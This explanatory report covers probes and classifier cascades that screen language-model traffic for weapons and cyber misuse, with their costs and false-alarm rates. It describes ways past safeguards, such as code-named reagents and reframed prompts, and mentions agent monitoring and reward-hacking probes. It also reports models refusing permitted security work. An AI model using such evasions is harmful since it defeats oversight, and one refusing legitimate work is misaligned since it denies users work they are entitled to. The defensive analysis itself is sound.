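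The paper's main claim is that Kelp beats the previous best method, an earlier probe, by more than 15 points in average F1. Its lead over RoBERTa, a text classifier with 125 million parameters, is smaller. RoBERTa averaged 79.9% on the same four test sets, about 4 points below Kelp. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two much larger text classifiers on their data. One of them, LlamaGuard 3, scored 88.8% on one test set, compared with Kelp's 83.3%, but did much worse than Kelp on another. Kelp is therefore competitive with text classifiers at a small fraction of their size, but not clearly more accurate than the best of them.

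None of these scores measures how early Kelp flags harmful content, because a flag on the last harmful token counts as much as a flag on the first.

### Qwen3Guard-Stream

Zhao and colleagues measured timing more directly. They divided responses into sentences and had people mark the earliest one that was unsafe or controversial. They kept the 813 responses on which the annotators agreed. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell within the marked sentence in about 86% of them.

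This is a good result, but a service that shows each token immediately could still reveal most of the harmful sentence before the probe flags it. Removing the disputed cases probably made the test easier, since the start of the harm is clearer in the cases that remain.

Reasoning was harder to monitor. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 samples that included the model's reasoning as well as its answer. In 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, a model can give several steps of a procedure. The delay matters less if the service hides the reasoning from users, because a late detection can still stop the answer.

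The training labels mark where harm begins. To find that point, Zhao and colleagues cut each unsafe response off after every token and had several language models continue it. They looked for the first token after which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe. A high share of unsafe continuations could mean only that the models tend to write harmful text, so another model also had to judge the text up to that token unsafe without any continuation. They labeled that token and every later one unsafe. This takes far more computation than Kelp's training, which needs only one label per response.

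To reduce false alarms, Qwen3Guard-Stream raises a flag only when two tokens in a row look unsafe. Its average F1 is about two points lower than that of the Qwen3Guard version that reads finished responses.

Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token of a response once. An ordinary text classifier that checked a 1,024-token response every 32 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, would process 16,896 tokens. The real gap can be smaller, because an ordinary classifier can avoid much of the rereading by storing its earlier computations, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. With either approach, the operator has to run a second language model alongside the first.

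The second model takes more compute than a probe but doesn't clearly detect more. Li and colleagues compared Kelp with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on three public datasets. Kelp scored 3.7 points higher on AEGIS 2.0, and the two were within 0.2 points of each other on WildGuard and BeaverTails. Unlike a probe, Qwen3Guard-Stream can monitor a model whose activations the operator can't access.

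Zhao and colleagues also tested the monitor Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens in a buffer. When the monitor flags unsafe text, CARE discards it and steers the model towards a safer continuation, with up to five attempts. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of responses that a larger Qwen model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% without reasoning and from 43.8% to 72.0% with reasoning.

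Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it, or 1.4 and 2 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful, so ordinary users would trigger far fewer retries. The system still let unsafe responses through. Even without reasoning, the larger Qwen model classified about 14% of the responses as unsafe, while the safety classifier WildGuard flagged about 4%.

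### Prefix Probing

Prefix Probing avoids the problem of partly displayed answers by judging the request alone. A model with safety training is more likely to begin with "I'm sorry" after a harmful request and with "Of course" after a harmless one. Yang and colleagues compare the two kinds of opening without waiting for the model to write either:

score = average log-probability of refusals − average log-probability of agreements

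Both averages are per token, so longer phrases don't count more. If the refusals average −0.4 and the agreements −2.9, the score is 2.5, which suggests a harmful request. If the refusals average −4.0 and the agreements −0.3, the score is −3.7.

The check is fast because the model has already processed the prompt and stored the intermediate results, so the server computes only the few extra tokens in each phrase. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reusing the stored results cut the added time from 246 to 15 milliseconds. These figures come from a different server and workload than those for Iris, so they don't show which would be faster in the same service.

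Hand-written phrases gave an AUROC of 0.299 on Qwen3-8B, which is worse than guessing. An automated search using a few dozen labelled prompts found phrases that raised the AUROC to 0.840. Phrases found for one model often worked poorly on models from other families, so a company would have to repeat the search when it changed models, much as it would have to retrain a probe.

On average, Prefix Probing did about as well as dedicated text classifiers. With Qwen2.5-72B it reached an F1 of 86.1%, compared with 85.6% for both WildGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard model that reads complete texts. But on WildGuardTest, which contains many jailbreaks, three versions of the method scored between 80.8% and 82.1%, while those two classifiers scored 88.9% and 89.7%.

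The method probably scores lower on jailbreaks because a successful jailbreak makes the model more likely to comply, which raises the probability of "Of course" and lowers the probability of "I'm sorry". An attack that gets past the model's refusals therefore also tends to get past this check. Zou and colleagues' experiment with nonsense suffixes suggests that a probe on activations need not have this weakness.

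## How do companies use probes in deployed systems?

The designs that Anthropic and Google have published pair a probe with a text classifier that is more accurate but takes more computation to run. The probe checks all traffic, and the classifier checks only the small share with suspicious probe scores. A probe that blocks users directly must almost never flag harmless exchanges, but one that only escalates to the classifier can flag dozens of them for every real attack, because each mistake uses a little extra computation and the user usually notices nothing.

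The first check can be a topic classifier instead of a probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI systems from 2025 that began with a fast classifier for the topic of a conversation, such as biology, and sent only conversations on a dangerous topic to a check that used more compute. Such a filter escalates even biology homework, most of which a good harm probe would let through. But a topic is easier to recognise than bad intent, so a topic filter may miss fewer attacks. Anthropic had tested probes in this role in its *Cost-Effective* study the same year and found that they gave more accuracy for the money.

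### One exchange in Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Sonnet's activations throughout every exchange. When its score exceeds a threshold, the software escalates the exchange to an exchange classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is a mixture of the two logits:

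final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The two weights are Anthropic's, but the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the software escalates an exchange when the probe's logit rises above −1 and blocks it when the final logit rises above 0. A user asks for a recipe in which the "food flavorings" are code names for chemical reagents, a trick that worked against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The prompt looks like a cooking question and the probe's logit is −3, so Sonnet starts to answer and the Haiku classifier doesn't check the exchange.

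At the 150th token of the answer, the probe's logit reaches −0.4. The software escalates the exchange, and the Haiku classifier reads the prompt together with the answer so far. Its logit is −2, which gives a final logit of −0.22 − 0.90 = −1.12, so the answer continues. By token 220, the answer has moved on to quantities and temperatures. The probe's logit is now +2.5, and the Haiku classifier reads the exchange again and gives a logit of −0.5. The final logit is 1.375 − 0.225 = 1.15, so the software blocks the rest of the answer.

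The Haiku classifier alone would have let this answer through. Anthropic's mixture still counts the probe's score after escalation, so with the probe at +2.5, the classifier's logit would have to be below about −3.1 for the system to release the exchange. Combining the scores makes use of the finding that the two monitors tend to make different mistakes.

The mixture can't correct a miss by the probe, though. If the probe's logit had stayed at −1.5, the whole answer would have reached the user, even if the Haiku classifier would have scored it +6. Suppose the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the final score catches 90% of those. The cascade then catches 85.5% of attacks, and even a perfect text classifier could raise this only to 95%. Developers therefore have good reason to set the escalation threshold low and accept many unnecessary escalations.

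In Anthropic's traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a Haiku classifier, and the complete system refused 0.05%. At those rates, the classifier would clear about 109 exchanges for every one that the system refused. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, the system would have refused about one exchange in 18.

These figures come from a shadow deployment, in which the system recorded its decisions on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 without acting on them. Anthropic's announcement calls the same month simply "deployment". The difference matters little for the amount of computation, because the probe and the classifier had to process the same traffic either way. It matters more for users' behaviour, because the system didn't block any exchanges, so nobody rephrased a request, complained, or learned anything about the threshold in response.

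### Where the savings come from

Cunningham and colleagues compare the computing cost of four successive designs, with the oldest set to 100.

| Design | What reads the traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | A classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5 reads prompts, and a smaller one reads responses | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier built on Haiku 3.5 reads prompts and responses | 150 |
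| Cascade of two text classifiers | A small model reads everything, and a Haiku 4.5 classifier reads about 10% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | A probe reads everything, and a Haiku 4.5 classifier reads about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than its predecessor because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the responses too. Anthropic accepted this at first because judging the response together with the prompt made the system harder to jailbreak. The two cascades kept that protection while using less compute.

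The cascade accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold drop from 150 to 27.8. A newer classifier model and more efficient serving software would have cut the figure about threefold even with the Haiku classifier reading everything. The cascade itself contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The probe made a much bigger difference. Let the cost of running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic be 1. The small text classifier costs about a third as much and has to read everything, so the cascade of two text classifiers costs

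1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The probe costs almost nothing, so the cascade with a probe costs about

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

The second figure is about an eighth of the first, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. The small text classifier accounted for about 77% of the older cascade's cost, and escalating fewer exchanges could not have brought the total below a third. With a probe, the cost is nearly proportional to the share of traffic it escalates.

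The same paper also reports a test on recorded attacks, in which a cascade with a probe did better than the Haiku classifier alone at a hundredth of its cost. Nearly all the cascade's cost comes from the Haiku classifier, so a 100-fold saving implies escalating only about 1% of traffic. At 5.5%, the saving is about 18-fold. The recorded attacks weren't aimed at this probe, so it makes sense to escalate more than the test required.

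According to Anthropic's announcement, the system adds roughly 1% to computation, far less than the 23.7% added by the company's first published classifiers. The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, but the system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Opus models are larger and more expensive to run, so the same screening would add a larger percentage to Sonnet's cost. The figure also covers only computation, and Reflection AI's server tests showed that a probe can slow a service far more than the computation it adds would suggest.

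### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues studied a cascade in which the probe can also flag a prompt on its own. The cascade has two thresholds for the probe's score. A prompt counts as harmless at or below the lower threshold and as an attack at or above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads only the prompts that score in between, and its answer replaces the probe's score.

The table applies both companies' rules to the same invented scores. Anthropic's software again escalates above −1 and blocks above 0. Google's system uses thresholds of −1 and +3, and Flash outputs "attack" whenever the text classifier's logit in the table is positive.

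| Probe's logit | Text classifier's logit | Anthropic's rule | Google's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | +6.0 | Released without a second check | Released without a second check |
| +0.8 | −3.0 | Final logit −0.91, released | Flash decides, released |
| +2.5 | −0.5 | Final logit 1.15, blocked | Flash decides, released |
| +5.0 | −7.0 | Final logit −0.40, released | Flagged without consulting Flash |

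In the last row, Anthropic's system avoids flagging a harmless exchange because the text classifier scores it as clearly harmless, whereas Google's system never sends the exchange to the text classifier. Skipping the classifier when the probe's score is high saves computation on the clearest attacks, but the probe must be very reliable at those scores. Clear attacks are a tiny part of ordinary traffic, so most of the savings in both systems must come from the many exchanges with low scores.

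Google's text classifier is an ordinary Gemini Flash model given written instructions, whereas Anthropic fine-tuned its classifier for the task. If an operator changed Flash's instructions to forbid a new kind of request, the probe would still apply the old policy until somebody retrained it, so it might never pass such requests on to Flash.

On Google's test prompts, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. It's unclear how that cost fits with the version that sends Flash 8% of the prompts. If all prompts cost the same to read, that version would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone, and a fiftieth would mean sending only about 2%. The lower figure may describe a version with a narrower gap between the thresholds, or the uncertain prompts may have been shorter than average. Using Flash sparingly clearly saves a great deal of money,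 but the evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weaker because the error bars are wide.

The study covers only prompts, but the probe the team selected could also follow a response as the model writes it. It would need to store only the last ten tokens' values and the highest window average so far. Even an attention probe that averages over the entire text can do this with little computation. For each head, the software keeps two running totals, one of the attention weights and one of the weights multiplied by the token scores. After each new token, it adds one term to each total and divides the second by the first. Kramár and colleagues include an algorithm for this because developers might otherwise assume every new token requires recomputing the whole average.

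Google DeepMind has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues call the deployment successful and write that their findings informed it. This does not establish that Gemini runs the cascade they studied. The deployed system could use one of the paper's probes with different thresholds, or without Flash.

### OpenAI, Reflection AI and Goodfire

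OpenAI added probes to its defences against cyberattacks in 2026, with GPT-5.6. In its account of preparing the later model Astra for release, OpenAI calls them activation classifiers and describes them as part of a significant improvement in robustness. They belong to the system-level layer of its safeguards, alongside the model's trained refusals and offline detection of abuse after the fact. OpenAI's assessment covers the whole layer, so the improvement can't be credited to the probes alone.

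OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade that monitors the company's own internal agents for unauthorised behaviour. Activation probes form "layer 0". The layers above them are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. Each layer uses more resources per case than the one below it and handles fewer cases. The system looks for misbehaving models rather than malicious users, but the same structure would suit misuse screening.

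Reflection AI's Iris probe is deployable in that it runs inside SGLang, which other companies also use to serve models. Its results come from recorded sessions and test servers, so they suggest what an operator could expect but don't show that the probe has stopped attacks in service. At its looser threshold, Iris flags about 5% of harmless sessions. That is far too many to block automatically, but it's close to the share of exchanges that Anthropic's probe escalates, so Iris would make more sense at this setting as the first stage of a cascade.

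A probe in open serving software also protects against misuse only if the operator chooses to use it. Users can't remove a probe from a model that a company serves through its own API, but anyone who runs the model's weights on their own hardware can leave the probe out.

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models, makes the broadest claims about scale. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) advertises "efficient, real-time detection" with probes. A model reward hacks when it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by finding the answer key to a test. A probe for reward hacking can run on the same serving infrastructure as a misuse probe. But the user is usually the victim of reward hacking, and detecting a model's cheating is no evidence that a probe can recognise an attacker who describes a break-in as routine maintenance.

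Anthropic's announcement also promotes internal probes as "harder to fool" because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output more easily than its internal representations. The good red-teaming result in *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't establish this claim, because the test covered the complete cascade, in which a text classifier also contributes to the decision. The cost comparison and the escalation rate are better supported, since both are reported in enough detail for a reader to check that they agree with each other.

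### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse before the model has written anything. If the flag comes later, the software can cut off the stream, as Anthropic's system does. Both methods are easy to build, but when a probe flags a harmless request, the user gets either no answer or an incomplete one.

A milder response allows a lower threshold. Suppose that stopping a harmful exchange is worth *b*, that interfering with a harmless one costs *c*, and that *p* is the probability that the exchange is harmful. Interfering is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or

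*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If *b* is 100 and the loss from a wrong refusal is 10, the company should refuse when the probability of harm is above about 9%. If another response stops the harm equally well but the loss to a harmless user is only 1, that response is worthwhile when the probability is above about 1%.

An operator would have to recalibrate the probe's scores on real traffic before using them as *p* in the formula, because harm is much more common in training data than in traffic. Suppose a probe gives accurate probabilities on data in which 22% of the examples are harmful, as in Reflection AI's training set, and is then used on traffic in which 0.1% of exchanges are harmful. If nothing else has changed, a score of 0.5 on that traffic means a probability of about 0.35%.

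One milder response is to pass the request to a weaker model, so that a harmless user still gets an answer but an attacker gets less capable help. This works well if the weaker model lacks the dangerous knowledge, but achieves little if any competent model could write the harmful answer. The operator also needs a separate probe for the weaker model.

Steering, as in the CARE system, keeps the same model but changes the answer. The cascade that Anthropic tested did not feed classifier signals directly into the model's choice of words, which Cunningham and colleagues list as a direction for future work. Steering is attractive for borderline questions, which often have a useful and harmless answer close to the dangerous one. But it gives a persistent attacker several different answers to learn from.

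Astra is the first model that OpenAI has designated as reaching its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that when an action is flagged, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex ask the user to review it before continuing, whereas a task running through the API stops. This difference makes sense because software that calls the API often has nobody available to respond.

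Asking the user for approval is a sensible way to catch an agent that is about to do something its user never wanted. It works poorly against misuse, because someone who has asked Astra to break into a hospital's network will approve the next step of the break-in. OpenAI's safeguards cover both problems, but user review can solve only the first without another check.

According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Evidence from several conversations can be much stronger than evidence from one. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless exchanges at random, a harmless user with 20 exchanges has only about a 0.1% chance of three or more flags.

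False alarms aren't random, though. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, asks similar questions every day and may set off the same false alarm every time. Counting flags would then single out the legitimate professionals whose work most resembles an attack. A company that counts flags needs a way to recognise such people, such as verifying their identity before giving them access.

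Human review is the most careful response and the slowest. In the example of a million exchanges, at two minutes per review, people would need over 1,800 hours to read everything the probe escalated and about 17 hours to read only what the full cascade refused. People can therefore review cases at the end of a cascade but can't replace its text classifier. Their decisions will nearly always come too late to affect a streamed answer, but they can still close an account or notice a new kind of attack that the developers should add to the training data.

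### Training the interruption into the model

Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, change the model itself instead of using a separate monitor. Developers fine-tune the model with a loss on its activations, so that internal states that would have led to a harmful answer no longer do, and the answer breaks down as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues call the method short-circuiting and group it with other ways of using a model's internals against misuse.

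This has advantages over a probe. It doesn't require copying activations to another program, it doesn't depend on a score that could arrive late, and someone with the model's weights can't simply leave it out, although they could try to train the change away.

Circuit breakers give the operator less control than probes do. A circuit breaker produces no score, so the operator can't adjust a threshold or send a suspicious case to a better classifier before interrupting. An interruption also leaves no record unless another monitor detects it. When the policy changes, the developers have to retrain the model that everybody uses and check that it has kept its ordinary abilities, whereas they can replace a probe without changing the model. A cascade has to treat suspicious cases differently from certain ones, which is much of the reason companies have preferred probes for this job. A developer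 could also use both methods together.

### Traffic that no monitor checks

The figures for a cascade cover only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in this coverage. About 50,000 people working for Anthropic's outside vendors used a route to its models where a software setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off the blocking. They generated around 133 million exchanges, and the vast majority of these workers could hold open-ended conversations.

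The same setting had switched off the logging, so an exchange that looked dangerous left no record for anyone to review. Anthropic could find it later only by going back to the raw transcripts, which it did by running Claude Sonnet 5 over the contractors' messages as a kind of text classifier. Such a review can identify people who misused a model, but it comes too late to block the answers they received.

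Anthropic had left the vendors to vet these people. It acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers, and that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026. A better probe would not have helped, but routinely comparing the number of exchanges served with the number screened would have, as would a rule that turning off blocking never turns off logging.

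Anthropic disclosed the problem, including the numbers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers its blocking safeguards, monitoring, incident response and disclosure.

### What the companies do not disclose

Anthropic has published the mixing weights, the share of traffic escalated and the relative costs of its system for Sonnet 4.5. It has not published the thresholds, the size of the Haiku model on which the costs depend, the cost in dollars, or how long users wait while the Haiku classifier reads an escalated exchange. There is a reasonable case for keeping the thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew them could more easily judge how close a failed attempt had come. That argument doesn't apply to the dollar cost or the wait, which are commercial secrets. Without those figures, another company can't tell whether it could afford to run the same design on its own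 servers.

When Google announced that probes were live in Gemini, it didn't give an escalation rate or a false-positive rate on live traffic, or explain what Gemini does after a flag. OpenAI's warning about Astra describes the safeguards as a group, so a user whose task stops can't tell from the warning whether the cause was an activation classifier, a text classifier or the model's own training. These gaps make it hard for outsiders to compare the companies even on simple questions, such as whether a probe ever blocks anyone without a second check.

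The most important missing number is recall on real traffic, the share of attacks that the probe catches. The companies may not know it themselves. They can count refusals, but an attack that the probe scores as harmless looks like any other exchange. To estimate how many attacks they miss, they would need a much better judge to read a random sample of the exchanges that were never escalated.

Such an audit needs to be large. Of a million exchanges in a system like Anthropic's, about 945,000 would go out without a second check. If auditors read 10,000 of these and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.03%, which could still mean about 280 missed attacks. The same million exchanges would produce 500 refusals, some of them false alarms. To be equally confident that no more than about 28 attacks were missed, auditors would have to read about 100,000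 exchanges and find no misuse.

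## How often are legitimate users blocked?

Anthropic's recent systems for blocking help with weapons refuse fewer than one in a thousand exchanges, so most people will never notice them. False alarms are more common for people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as biologists and security engineers, and an average over all traffic doesn't show this.

### When harm is rare

Suppose that ten exchanges in a million are harmful. A monitor with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches nine or ten of them, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges. If *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is:

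precision = recall × *h* / (recall × *h* + false-positive rate × (1 − *h*))

In this example, about 1% of flags are correct. A flag is strong evidence of harm, because it multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.001, or 950. But the odds start at 1 in 100,000, so after a flag they are still only about 1 in 100.

Better recall would hardly change this, since a perfect monitor would catch only half an attack more per million exchanges. A lower false-positive rate makes a much bigger difference:

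| False-positive rate | False alarms per million exchanges | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of harmful exchanges. The lowest refusal rate Anthropic's team has reported on real traffic is 0.036%, which is 36 times the rate in the last row.

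### From one exchange to a session

Even a low rate of false flags adds up over a long session. If a system wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* exchanges is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ. This chance is about 5% for 100 exchanges and 39% for 1,000.

False alarms within a session are not independent, because the exchanges share most of their context. Sebastian van de Meer describes such a false alarm from the user's side in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Citing Anthropic's help pages, he notes that the classifiers on recent Claude Opus models check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A file that looks like malware can therefore trigger a flag on every exchange that includes it, whatever the user asks.

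False alarms also clustered in Reflection AI's results. The rates that Alfano and colleagues report imply that the Iris probe, at its looser threshold, flagged about 370 chunks in wholly harmless traces, which averaged about 13 chunks each. If the flags had been spread at random over traces of equal length, they would have appeared in about 350 of the 3,454 traces, but they appeared in only 188. Differences in length probably explain part of the gap.

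Clustering concentrates the same number of false flags on fewer people. In the extreme case, a false-flag rate of 0.05% would mean that one session in 2,000 had every exchange blocked and the rest had none. Someone in that session would find the service useless, even though the average rate was low.

### Refusals on real traffic

Anthropic's first published classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues give lower rates for the four designs they compared in *Constitutional Classifiers++*:

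| Design | Share of traffic refused | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 360 |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 500 |

The cascade with a probe uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two text classifiers, but it refuses 140 more exchanges per million. The probe may be responsible, because on its own it flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did, and its score still counts for slightly more than half of the final decision after escalation. But the comparison was not controlled, since the two cascades were tested on different Claude models and their users may have asked different things.

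Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in its refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop can't be due to the probe or the cascade, because the team's own version of the old two-classifier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The new rate is about 32% lower than that.

The announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper counts every refused query, including any real attacks. The classifiers' rate of wrongful refusals should therefore be somewhat lower. If 100 of the 500 refusals per million queries were correct, the rate would be 0.04%. But the figure leaves out harmless requests that Claude itself declines, and a user would see little difference between those refusals and the classifiers'.

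It is also unclear how long the team measured these rates. The main text reports a month of shadow deployment for the system with a probe, but an appendix reports that all four rates come from the first week after deployment.

### Setting a threshold on harmless chats

To choose a threshold, developers run the monitor on a large set of harmless conversations. If they will accept a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they put the threshold just below the highest 0.1% of scores. With 10,000 conversations, only ten scores lie above it. Chance alone would make that number vary by about three from one sample to the next, so setting the threshold precisely takes a much larger sample.

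A text classifier that gives whole-number scores can also give many conversations the same score, so lowering the threshold by one point may flag too many of them at once. In Reflection AI's calibration data, the stricter setting allowed each monitor to flag up to 1% of 3,846 harmless traces. Iris flagged 38, while the text monitor Kimi K3 flagged 23 and could not get closer to the limit.

Even a large sample can give the wrong refusal rate if its users differ from the system's actual users. Anthropic's team set both the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The WildChat rate was too high for both and didn't reflect the nearly twofold difference between them.

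For specialists, the same method can be far too optimistic. Suppose that 1% of traffic comes from working biologists, and that a monitor wrongly flags 2% of their exchanges but only 0.03% of everyone else's. The overall rate is

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.03% ≈ 0.05%

which looks the same as Anthropic's. But a biologist with 20 exchanges a day would have about a one-in-three chance of a false flag every day, if the errors were independent.

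A company can find such groups by measuring false alarms separately for each profession or type of task. It could then add more harmless examples from those groups to the training data, or give the groups their own thresholds. Both options need conversations from specialists, which are scarcer than ordinary chats and take an expert to label. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data closer to production traffic and on synthetic examples that mark the boundary of permitted content, but leave this to future work.

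### Security work is the hard case

A defender may need to reproduce an attack to check that a fix works, so the commands can be identical to an attacker's. Reflection AI's main test set has many difficult harmless traces like this, and all the monitors flagged about 5% of them at the looser setting, as the team intended when it set the thresholds. The table compares this rate with the monitors' results on the 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from SWE-chat.

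| Monitor | Difficult harmless traces flagged, loose | Coding sessions flagged, loose | Coding sessions flagged, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | 5.44% | 0.56% | 0.09% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.85% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.75% | 0.09% | 0.00% |

Iris flagged ordinary coding sessions about a tenth as often as difficult harmless traces. A company that reported only the coding rate would greatly underestimate how often its security customers are wrongly flagged, while reporting only the rate for difficult traces would overstate the problem for everyone else.

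The text monitors did better than Iris on ordinary coding. At the looser setting, Iris flagged 18 sessions, while the three text monitors flagged none, one and three. The comparison gives the text monitors an advantage, because each read a whole session at once, or a few large parts of a very long one, and used a threshold set for reading that way. A text monitor that checked the session continuously, as Iris does, would have had more chances to raise a false alarm.

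These false-positive rates measure how often a monitor flags requests that its policy allows, so they miss any legitimate work that the policy itself blocks. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work", though it is trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. A penetration tester blocked by these safeguards may be a legitimate user, but a more accurate probe would not help them, because the monitor is already doing what its developers wanted.

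Such safeguards have blocked some defenders during real incidents. *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (Alissa Irei, TechTarget, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion by AI agents. Its staff had 17,600 intrusion logs to analyse and tried to use Claude Opus and Claude Fable to examine the attack commands and malicious code. The models largely refused, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own servers.

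The security company ExtraHop had a similar problem in a lab exercise. Many models refused to investigate a known Windows vulnerability when the team named it and asked about signs of an attack. Although the purpose was the same, most of them completed the task once the team described the problem as a server making connections it shouldn't make. One major model refused every version.

Ordinary developers can also be blocked. In *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, Patrick Cornelißen (2026) describes an engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the analysis with an open-weight model instead. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows security research on a user's own systems, and that a block doesn't in itself mean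 the user has broken the rules.

These cases don't show how common the problem is, or whether a probe caused any of the refusals. But they do show a harm that refusal rates don't measure. When a security team moves to an open-weight model on its own hardware, the provider can no longer monitor the team's harmless traffic, which it could have used to improve its classifiers.

### Escalation, fallback and separate thresholds

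Sending the requests a probe flags to a text classifier clears many of the probe's false alarms, but it works less well when both monitors lack the same information. For example, whether a scan of a company's network is legitimate depends on whether the company agreed to it, and an attacker can claim permission as easily as an employee can. A larger text classifier receives the same claim and cannot check it either.

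Falling back to a weaker model at least lets the user continue. When the safeguards stopped van de Meer's session with Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and a notice warned that the safeguards can sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Another remedy is to use separate thresholds for the user's requests and the model's responses. Harmless requests and harmless responses can score in quite different ranges, so a single threshold may flag too many of one or miss too much harm in the other.

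Alfano and colleagues first set one threshold for requests and another for the model's reasoning, answers and tool calls, so that only a small share of harmless chunks of each kind exceed their threshold. They then move both thresholds by the same amount until the monitor flags no more than the allowed share of harmless traces. For example, if the thresholds start at 1.0 and 3.0 and the adjustment is +0.5, the final thresholds are 1.5 and 3.5. The monitor would then flag a request that scores 2.0 but not an answer with the same score.

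The method kept the error rates for requests and outputs close together. At the looser setting, Iris flagged 10.5% of harmless request chunks and 10.9% of harmless output chunks. The method needs labelled examples of both requests and outputs, and the team didn't test other ways of setting the two thresholds together. It also can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who sends the same request.

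### Verified access

A company can get some of the missing information by verifying who its users are. If harm is ten times rarer among verified users, a flag at the same probe score is much less likely to be correct for them. If the probe's logit accurately represents the log-odds of harm, the company could raise the threshold for verified users by ln 10, or about 2.3, and be just as sure of each flag as before.

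Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives verified security professionals access with fewer blocks. It has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
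| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their registration details and confirm that they use security controls such as multi-factor authentication and replacing access keys at least every seven days. These controls are needed because a stolen account with weaker misuse safeguards would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also run background checks and give evidence of its work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.

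The requirements are reasonable for a large security company but harder for a newcomer to meet. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers, among other things. An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, so someone who writes exploits independently can't qualify for the tier that covers that work. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems by default, and a firm that tests its clients' systems has to apply separately for each service.

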